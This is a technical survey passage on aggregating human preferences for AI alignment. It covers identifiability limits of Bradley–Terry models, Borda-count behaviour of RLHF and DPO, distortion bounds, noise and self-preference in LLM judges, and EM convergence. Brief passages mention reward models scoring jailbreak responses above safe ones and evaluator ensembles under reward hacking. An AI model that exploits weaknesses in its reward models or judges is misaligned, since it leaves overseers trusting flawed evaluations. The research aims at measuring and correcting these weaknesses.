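*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with just two Bradley–Terry raters, each equally likely to supply any label, no algorithm can guarantee a bound on the error in its estimates of their average utilities. Suppose A beats B two-thirds of the time overall. If both raters pick A two-thirds of the time, the gap in average utility between A and B is 0.69. If one picks A 96.7% of the time and the other 36.7%, the gap is 1.41, and it grows without limit as the first rater gets closer to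 always picking A. With two equally common raters, the win rate still shows which of two responses has the higher average utility. That guarantee doesn't hold in world two because its groups differ in size.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the impossibility to any continuous link. One of their proofs modifies an arbitrary population of raters. For example, we can keep a representative 1% of raters, multiply their utilities by 100 and make everyone else indifferent, with a utility of zero for every response. The average utilities stay the same, but every win rate now lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. Keeping a smaller share of raters, and scaling up their utilities to match, brings the win rates as close to 50% as we like, so any fixed number of comparisons will be too few for some populations.

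These are worst-case results. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem that two types can usually be recovered when there are enough responses.

### Standard training follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that it beats a randomly drawn alternative, so the top-ranked response may not have the highest average utility.

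Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. They assume unlimited data, a free utility for each response, and pairs whose members come independently from a distribution $D$. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each utility is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

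The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted utility. Training then raises the probability of that response by a larger factor. Shirali and colleagues show that the same is true of DPO.

This explains why Bradley–Terry ranked B above A in Xing's example of limited attention, even though A beat B head to head. With equal sampling, A won 59.9% of its comparisons and B won 64.1%.

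The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. That assumption is plausible for random noise, but much less so when a response matters little to most people and a great deal to a few.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, which can benefit bland responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader:

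| Summary | Prefers long | Prefers short | Slightly prefers medium | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so DPO favours it.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters see. In another example, there are two equally common types of rater. The first type gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average utility. Suppose the first two responses are equally common in the data. DPO prefers the second response to the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but reverses that preference if the third makes up 4%, even though the raters' utilities are the same in both cases.

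Shirali and colleagues estimated different groups' utilities from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this could happen with real opinions. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136. The researchers simulated the comparisons from an assumed choice model, but the underlying disagreements came from real respondents.

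When a language model writes the responses, the way it tends to write determines which alternatives are compared. Halpern and colleagues note that a model may express one answer in many slightly different ways, and each paraphrase counts as a separate alternative. Procaccia and colleagues propose a modified loss that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. This makes the result less sensitive to duplicates, but it doesn't recover average utility.

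Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical case of hidden context in HH-RLHF, the public dataset in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response:

| Training labels | Harmful response scored above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
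| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without recording which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A developer may want harmlessness to take priority on jailbreak prompts, but the combined comparisons don't record which standard a rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of utilities for each response and judge the response by the low end of that distribution. In one version, this reduced the share of harmful responses scored above safe ones from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The estimated distributions depend partly on the assumption that the utilities of different responses are independent.

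### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(b\,(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $b$ means more consistent choices. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may provide only half the highest achievable average utility.

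If each rater makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

Choosing the response with the highest Borda count guarantees at most the square of this number:

| $b$ | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
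| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The average utility gap can't be recovered from the win rate because the logistic function is curved. It could be if the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with the gap. But the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so a few people with strong preferences affect the win rate less than they affect the average.

For example, suppose $b = 5$ and about 20% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the anonymous comparisons don't show which response is special.

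Gölz and colleagues find much larger possible losses for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting a reward model and then training the policy to maximize its scores, when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. In that case, distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. Here is an example based on their proof, with $b = 10$:

| Response | Utility for nearly everyone | Utility for 1 rater in 5,000 | Average utility | Chance of beating C |
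|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0223% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0245% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

If almost every comparison involves C, Bradley–Terry ranks B above A. This ranking doesn't matter if the trained policy can produce C. But if the reference policy almost never produces C, a limit on KL divergence may leave only A and B to choose from, and RLHF will then favour B, even though its average utility is 1/500 of A's.

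The example is extreme because A and B must each make up less than about one in 21,000 of the sampled responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond to the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* with a more detailed analysis of RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme rewards can be. They call RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" in the subtitle. They focus on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the model produced before RLHF, which also produces the result in the example above.

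Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without a KL limit. Without using a reward model, it looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the limit. In the example, it would favour A, which beats B 73% of the time.

The one test with a real language model suggests the problem is smaller. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and used the labels to train Llama-3-8B. With anonymous labels, the reward model ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the raters' average utilities, and DPO did so for 67.4%. They then sampled one label from each type until all three agreed, and trained on the agreed label. This raised the figures to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO. The method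 works because, when the types are equally common and each follows a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B equal the sum of the types' utility gaps. It requires knowing each rater's type.

### Majority targets need only the win rates

The impossibility results apply to average utility, but a developer may have a different target, such as the Condorcet winner, which is the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Anonymous comparisons identify the Condorcet winner, if it exists, because it depends only on the win rates. A is the Condorcet winner in both of the worlds with a 60% win rate, so a developer who wants to follow the majority doesn't need to know which world is real.

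The same is true of a developer who wants to match people's preferences by giving A 60% of the time and B 40% when 60% of people prefer A. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this preference matching in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that with more than two responses, a distribution can match every win rate only if the win rates fit Bradley–Terry.

Identifiability is not a sufficient reason to choose a target. The majority target, for example, ignores how much the grant matters to the low-income students. Shirali and colleagues defend average utility on the grounds that a different constant can be added to each rater type's utilities without changing that type's choices. Suppose one type gives A and B utilities of 4 and 1, and an equally common type gives them 0 and 2. A has the higher average, while B is better for whichever type is worse off. If we add 5 to both of the second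 type's utilities, A still has the higher average, but now A is also better for the worse-off type. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only rankings by weighted averages of the types' utilities are unaffected by such shifts. But anonymous comparisons do not generally identify those averages.

Standard training may also miss a majority target that can be identified from the data. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Red still has the highest Borda count, with 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6, because everyone prefers it to green. If red and blue were equally common in the data and green made up less than a fifth of the sampled colours, blue would have the highest Borda count.

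Xiao and colleagues argue that this happens less in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that when every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, reward modelling ranks the Condorcet winner of those labels first, if one exists. With one label per pair, a response's Borda count is its number of wins, and the Condorcet winner wins every comparison it is in.

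However, the winner in the recorded labels may not be the population's winner. Suppose a different random person from the colour example labels each pair. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. Red is therefore the most likely winner, even though a majority prefers blue. A reward model trained on many similar prompts will also combine their labels, so the population's win rates and the Borda count matter again.

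Taking a majority vote on each pair before training is more reliable. Xiao and colleagues show that if developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice, reward modelling follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. Blue then comes first with two wins, ahead of red with one. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already combine labels this way. But a small panel can easily get the majority wrong. When 60% of people prefer blue to red, a random panel of five favours blue only 68% of the time, compared with about 98% for a panel of 101.

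Some populations have no Condorcet winner. If a third of people rank three responses abc, a third bca and a third cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. Nash learning without a KL limit would produce each response a third of the time, the only policy that no other policy beats on average. The win rates are enough to identify that policy too.

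## What do a model's judgements reveal about human preferences?

What we can learn about people's preferences from a judge model's labels depends on how often, and in which cases, those labels differ from the ones people would give. Statisticians call this a noisy channel, in which the input is a human preference and the output is a label that is sometimes wrong.

### The judge as a noisy channel

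Suppose two language models, A and B, answer the same large set of prompts, and people prefer A's answer on a share $t$ of them. If the judge gives the wrong label with probability $e$ on every prompt, it prefers A on a share

$$p = t(1-e) + (1-t)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{p-e}{1-2e}.$$

A judge that prefers A 60% of the time is consistent with very different true shares:

| Flip rate $e$ | True share $t$ |
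|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 40% | 100% |

Even if we assume that the judge is right more often than wrong, its labels only place the true share between 60% and 100%.

The range widens if the judge makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses two rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is how often the judge picks A when people prefer A, and specificity, $q_0$, is how often it picks B when people prefer B. Then

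$$p = t\,q_1 + (1-t)(1-q_0), \qquad t = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If the judge's error rates are unknown, its picking A on 60% of prompts is consistent with almost any true share of prompts where people prefer A. If the judge picks A on 90% of the prompts where people prefer A and on 47% of those where they prefer B, the true share is about 30%. If those rates are 65% and 15%, the true share is 90%.

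The second formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that it works only if sensitivity and specificity do not add up to 1. If they do, the judge picks A equally often whichever answer people prefer. A sum close to 1 magnifies errors. At 1.2, for example, an error of 2 percentage points in $p$ becomes an error of 10 points in $t$. Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires human labels for some of the prompts.

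A single pair is even harder to interpret when people disagree about it. The judge has no information about whose preference to reproduce, so its label is independent of any individual's. If 70% of people prefer A and the judge picks A 60% of the time, it agrees with a randomly chosen person 54% of the time. This agreement rate would be the same whether the 60% came from a noisy imitation of the population or from something unrelated to people. A developer needs many pairs with known human splits to learn how a judge's win rates vary with human opinion.

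### Errors that depend on length, position or authorship

Random flips are the mildest kind of error. They pull every win rate towards 50%, but if the flip rate is below half and the same for every pair, the majority's choice still wins.

Flipped labels can sometimes be detected from the judge's comparisons. Suppose human preferences follow Bradley–Terry, with people preferring A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C equally often, and the judge flips 10% of labels. Both win rates fall to 68.5%, from which Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 82.5% of the time, but the judge prefers A only 80.5% of the time. With enough direct comparisons of A and C, a developer could detect the flips, but only by assuming that the logistic link correctly describes human preferences.

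A judge might reproduce the human label 80% of the time and pick the longer response the rest of the time. If it prefers A on 60% of prompts, the true share is 50% if A's responses are longer and 75% if B's are. Such a judge can also reverse a majority. If people prefer A on 45% of prompts and A's responses are longer, the judge prefers A on 56%, and collecting more of its labels makes that estimate more precise without correcting it. If the bias instead adds a constant to the apparent utility of long responses, it can't be detected from the fit, like the bonus for confident tone discussed earlier.

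A small difference in a judge's error rates between two products can make the worse one look better. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a judge that passes or fails answers from two versions of a product. If its error rates are the same for both versions, its errors only shrink the measured difference. In his example, 65% of the new version's answers are good, compared with 63% of the old version's, and the judge fails 95% of bad answers from both. If it passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, the new version's overall pass rate is 0.25 percentage points lower.

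In practice, a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answer. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers, its sensitivity plus specificity was 1.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 1.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured position and authorship effects in 9,312 judgements by four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The judges chose the response shown first 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Independent random errors can't explain a reversal rate that high, because a judge that picks A with probability $p$ in either order gives two different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. Averaging over both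 orders cancels a pure position effect, but it also turns every reversed pair into a tie and so loses any real preference the judge had between the two responses.

No judge in this experiment saw its own responses, but each family's responses still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. It is important to compare different judges on the same responses. Simply comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, largely because Qwen wrote better responses. Awuni and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains part of the effect. Same-family text was about twice as probable per token under the judge's own model, and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%. In a self-labelling loop, both responses come from the same model, but a familiarity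 bias would still favour the one more probable under the policy.

Models vary more in whether they favour their own responses. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses of about equal quality. Each model's score was how often it chose its own response in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given response in both orders when neither was its own. Scores ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with eight models favouring themselves and nine favouring others. However, two other judge models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which pairs were equal. If those two undervalue a style that both the tested model and people like, the method counts a preference that people share as self-preference. Three human experts grouped especially close responses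 by quality and agreed with the two judges on 79.8% of pairs.

Evidence on length is less direct. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Judges evidently rely on length more than people do when assessing verbosity, but this doesn't establish that they prefer long answers.

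### One judge, several orderings

Repeated comparisons identify a judge's own win rates, but whether they also identify the preferences behind those win rates is a separate question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on it.

Researchers studied seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. They used four wordings of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders, labelled the options with random letters and repeatedly sampled answers under every condition.

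The choices often formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested whether one score per item, plus independent noise, could explain such patterns, and rejected this in nearly every case, even with the wording and order held fixed. The average violation exceeded what noise would produce by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The test approximates each item's score by its Borda count, so the smallest violations deserve little weight. A distribution over rankings, as in Block and Marschak's model, can produce cycles.

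Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each comparison, the model draws ordering $k$ and then picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}),$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ordering and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a coin flip. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Several orderings also appeared in tasks with correct answers. In two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings, with 41% of the weight between them, Denver is the third-largest of the 50 cities. In its main ordering, Denver is 41st. A separate ordering can therefore reflect confusion about a fact as well as a difference in values.

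The researchers tested the model's predictions by hiding all comparisons of a fifth of the pairs, fitting the model to the rest and repeating this until they had tested every pair. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden win rates at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

Better prediction is good evidence against a single ordering, but it doesn't show that the fitted orderings are the only ones that would predict as well. The likelihood uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, so these are anonymous comparisons. Counting doesn't rule out a unique answer, because 50 items give 1,225 win rates and five noisy orderings have 254 unknowns. But Zhang and colleagues proved generic identifiability only for two Bradley–Terry types, and the coin flips add an ambiguity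 of their own. These two judges have identical win rates on every pair:

- One ordering, with a coin flip 20% of the time.
- The same ordering 80% of the time without coin flips, any second ordering 10% of the time, and the exact reverse of the second ordering 10% of the time.

The second ordering and its reverse cancel out, as opposite types do in Chidambaram and colleagues' analysis. Win rates therefore can't even determine whether this judge has one ordering or three, so the answer depends on the fit's prior assumptions.

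Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that such models can have identifiability problems. When they simulated data from their own model, the fit recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, especially when the orderings were similar or coin flips dominated. They also say that correlated noise could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent check on the orderings they found.

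As with Fishburn's populations, the missing information is which answers to different questions come from the same ordering. Each fresh sample is generated without access to earlier ones, so if the judge draws a new ordering each time, a thousand samples are like single answers from a thousand anonymous raters. Asking several questions in one context, meaning the text that the model processes together, is more like questioning one rater repeatedly. If an ordering persists through the context, the answers will have correlations that reveal it, and three yes/no answers can be enough to identify two orderings under Kruskal's condition.

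A weakness of this approach is that a model's second answer may agree with its first simply because the first is visible. A standard language model carries only the text from one answer to the next, so the ordering can persist only through what the model has already written. A developer could test for this effect by inserting an answer that the model didn't give and checking whether later answers change to match.

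The ambiguity may not matter for training, because two judges with the same win rates produce the same training data if every label comes from a fresh sample. It does matter for describing a judge's values or adjusting one of its orderings without changing the rest.

### Several judges

If one judge's error rate is unknown, an obvious remedy is to ask several judges and see how often they agree. Dawid and Skene worked out the standard way to do this in 1979, for human observers. Each pair has a hidden correct label $z$, each judge $j$ has its own error rates, and the votes are independent once $z$ is fixed:

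$$P(v_1,\dots,v_m) = \sum_z P(z)\prod_{j=1}^m P(v_j \mid z)$$

This is a latent-type model with pairs in place of raters and judges in place of questions. Three judges are therefore generically enough to identify, without any human labels, the error rates and the share of pairs with each label. Which label means "A is better" remains ambiguous, but assuming that judges are usually right settles it.

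The method depends on independent errors. Suppose three judges each detect some feature of the responses correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the feature favours A as often as B. The feature could be quality, or it could be polish, in a population that prefers the more polished response only 60% of the time:

| What the judges detect | Unanimous votes | Each judge's true accuracy | True accuracy when unanimous |
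|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Polish | 52% | 56% | 59.7% |

Every pattern of votes is equally common in both cases, so the Dawid–Skene model estimates 80% accuracy in both. The hidden label it recovers is whatever makes the judges agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that, without an external anchor or further assumptions, neither numerical scores nor the disagreement between judges can identify an error that all the judges share. The anchor must itself be free of that error. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) shows that, in a model with reference measurements, a bias that affects judges and references equally cannot be distinguished in the observed data from more variation in the truth.

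Language models do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. A common summary of a panel of $m$ judges is its effective size,

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Majority voting was right on 72.0% of items and the Dawid–Skene method on 70.7%, although independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs,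 the effective size was 2.0.

More capable judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared groups of judges on 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective size | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
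| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Frontier judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlated errors among accurate models, but it found the same pattern among models from the same developer. The mixed panel had the most independent evidence but was less accurate than the three frontier judges, so effective size doesn't measure accuracy.

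Some of the frontier judges' shared errors could be mistakes in the reference labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three judges were each right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, each would appear to be 92% accurate and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely change the correlation for their ten-judge open-weight panel, but that is a weaker test because those judges make many more errors of their own than the frontier judges do. When every judge disagrees with the reference label, the votes and labels alone can't show which is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, and lists literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the raters as possible reasons.

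Some shared errors can be detected without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "x > y" and "x < y". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. Similarly, two preference judges share an error if both pick whichever response comes first, even when the order is swapped. But this kind of check misses consistent errors, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, or always picking the longer response, and these are the errors that training data would reinforce most consistently.

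### Reporting what is good or predicting what raters say

Human labels would expose judges that reward polish, unless the human raters reward it too. In that case, two different kinds of judge can pass the same checks. A reporter picks the response that is actually better, while a rater-predictor picks the response that a human rater would pick. Their labels differ only where raters make mistakes, such as the lapses of attention that Xing models.

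Suppose raters choose the worse response on 5% of pairs. A judge that always reports the better response then agrees with them 95% of the time, as does a judge that predicts their choices but makes random errors on 5% of pairs. A judge that predicts their choices perfectly agrees 100% of the time, so selecting or training judges for agreement with raters favours prediction over reporting on the pairs where raters choose the worse response. The Rogan–Gladen correction also favours prediction, because it counts every disagreement with the human label as the judge's error. Li (2026) explains in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* that an agreement score is always relative to a chosen reference, which may be a group of people, a set of rules or a stronger model.

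Reading a judge model's internal activations doesn't automatically resolve the ambiguity. Gorbett and colleagues used labelled claims to train linear probes, simple classifiers that read those activations, to recognize true claims. The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated between models as the errors in those answers. They caution that probes trained without labels can pick up a prominent feature unrelated to truth, and a rater's likely opinion could be such a feature.

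A developer who wants to measure what a population currently prefers should use the rater-predictor, because it reproduces raters' judgements, including their mistakes. The reporter is needed to learn what people would prefer with better information. The two judges can be told apart only on comparisons where raters are wrong and someone has another way of knowing it.

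## Does expectation-maximization find the right latent preferences?

EM-DPO and MoPLEx look for latent types with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between sorting raters into types and estimating each type's preferences. Each step depends on the result of the other, so EM has to start from a guess. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named the method and gave its general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*.

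### Climbing a lower bound

Suppose each rater casts one anonymous vote between responses A and B. A share $w$ of raters are type 1 and pick A with probability $a$, and the rest are type 2 and pick A with probability $b$. The log-likelihood of a vote $v$ is $\log \sum_z p_\theta(v,z)$, where $z$ is the rater's type and $\theta = (w, a, b)$ is unknown.

The sum inside the logarithm makes this hard to maximize directly. EM replaces it with a lower bound, using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). For any probabilities $q(z)$ over the two types,

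$$\log \sum_z p_\theta(v,z) \;\ge\; \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{p_\theta(v,z)}{q(z)}.$$

The two sides differ by the KL divergence between $q$ and $p_\theta(z \mid v)$, the probability of each type given the vote, so they are equal when $q$ matches those probabilities.

The E-step sets $q$ to match under the current parameters. The probability that a vote for A came from type 1, and the same for a vote for B, are

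$$\gamma_A = \frac{wa}{wa+(1-w)b}, \qquad \gamma_B = \frac{w(1-a)}{w(1-a)+(1-w)(1-b)}.$$

The M-step holds $q$ fixed and chooses the parameters that maximize the bound over all the votes. If a share $s$ of votes goes to A, this gives

$$w' = s\gamma_A + (1-s)\gamma_B, \qquad a' = \frac{s\gamma_A}{w'}, \qquad b' = \frac{s(1-\gamma_A)}{1-w'}.$$

In effect, EM splits each vote between the types in proportion to its current beliefs and then counts.

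The likelihood never falls, because the bound equals the log-likelihood at the old parameters, the M-step can't lower the bound, and the log-likelihood at the new parameters is at least as high as the bound. Dempster and colleagues prove that this also holds if the M-step improves the bound without maximizing it. This weaker condition matters for language models because nobody can maximize exactly over billions of weights.

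### What the ascent property leaves open

Expectation-maximization (EM) never lowers the likelihood, but it can converge to a point that doesn't maximize it. *On the convergence properties of the EM algorithm* (Wu, 1983) gives conditions under which EM can converge only to stationary points, where the likelihood has zero slope. If the likelihood has a single peak and is smooth enough, EM reaches that peak. Otherwise, the stationary point may be a lower peak or a saddle, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms* (Vaida, 2005) cites a case in which EM converges to a local minimum.

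Vaida also gives an example in which EM's answer depends on its starting point, using 12 observations of two correlated variables, with the second value missing from eight of them. EM converges to a correlation of 0.58 from a positive starting value and −0.58 from a negative one, but if it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, at a saddle point. The two non-zero answers fit this small dataset equally well, though more complete observations would normally make one of them fit better.

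*Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) notes that the parameters can also diverge to infinity while the likelihood converges. This could happen for a Bradley–Terry type in which one response never loses, since that response's best-fitting utility is infinite.

None of these results shows that the best fit is unique. Dempster and colleagues point out that when the observed data do not identify the parameters, the likelihood has a ridge of equally high points. They state that EM converges to one point on the ridge, but their proof contains an error. They infer from a small sum of squared step lengths that the steps cover only a small distance. A hundred steps of 0.1 in the same direction have squared lengths that sum to 1, yet they cover a distance of 10. Vaida's convergence theorem doesn't cover likelihoods with ridges, and he cites an example by Boyles in which an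 algorithm with partial M-steps never converges to a single point.

### The same votes, two populations

For anonymous votes, we can work out directly what happens on the ridge. Suppose A gets 70% of the votes, and two developers run EM from different starting guesses:

| | Share of type 1 | Type 1 picks A | Type 2 picks A | Predicted vote for A | Log-likelihood per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
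| First start | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.632 |
| One step later | 0.542 | 0.862 | 0.509 | 70% | −0.611 |
| Second start | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | −0.693 |
| One step later | 0.66 | 0.955 | 0.206 | 70% | −0.611 |

With the first starting values, a vote for A comes from type 1 with probability 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, and a vote for B comes from type 1 with probability 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. The new share of type 1 is therefore 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.542. The other entries are calculated the same way.

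Both developers' estimates stop changing after one step. The M-step makes $w'a'$ equal to $0.7\gamma_A$ and the predicted vote for A equal to 0.7, so the next E-step computes $0.7\gamma_A/0.7 = \gamma_A$, the same value as before. The same is true of $\gamma_B$. This holds for any starting guess with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

The two solutions fit the votes perfectly but describe very different raters. In the first, type 2 is close to indifferent and nobody leans towards B. In the second, 34% of raters pick B about 79% of the time. If a developer trained a separate policy for each type, the second policy would be nearly neutral under the first solution and strongly favour B under the second. Since both solutions fit equally well, the starting guess determined which types expectation-maximization found.

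The outcome is different if each rater votes on the pair three times and the records show which votes belong together. Suppose half of raters pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 50% of the time, so A again gets 70% of the votes. With unlimited data and independent votes within each type, 42.7% of raters pick A three times, 30.9% twice, 20.1% once and 6.3% never. One step of EM from the first start gives a type 1 share of 0.595 and probabilities of 0.856 and 0.470. One step from the second gives a type 1 share of 0.725 and probabilities of 0.853 and 0.296. Both runs then converge to the true population, because these frequencies are enough to identify two types.

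### Bad optima in an identifiable model

EM can also choose the wrong types when the data identify the right ones. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) study equally large groups whose members have normally distributed measurements with the same known spread, so only the groups' averages are unknown. Unlimited data would identify these averages. But Jin and colleagues show that with three or more groups, the likelihood can have peaks that are not global maxima even with unlimited data, which disproves an earlier conjecture.

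Suppose the true averages are −5, 5 and 100, with a standard deviation of 1, and EM starts with one estimate near 0 and two near 100. The estimate near 0 is much closer than the others to every observation from the first two groups, so the E-step assigns it almost all the responsibility for both groups, and it stays halfway between them. The two estimates near 100 share the third group and have almost no responsibility for the first two, so neither moves towards those groups. The log-likelihood at this false solution is about 8.1 lower per observation than at the true averages, and Jin and colleagues show that moving the groups further apart can make the gap as large as we like.

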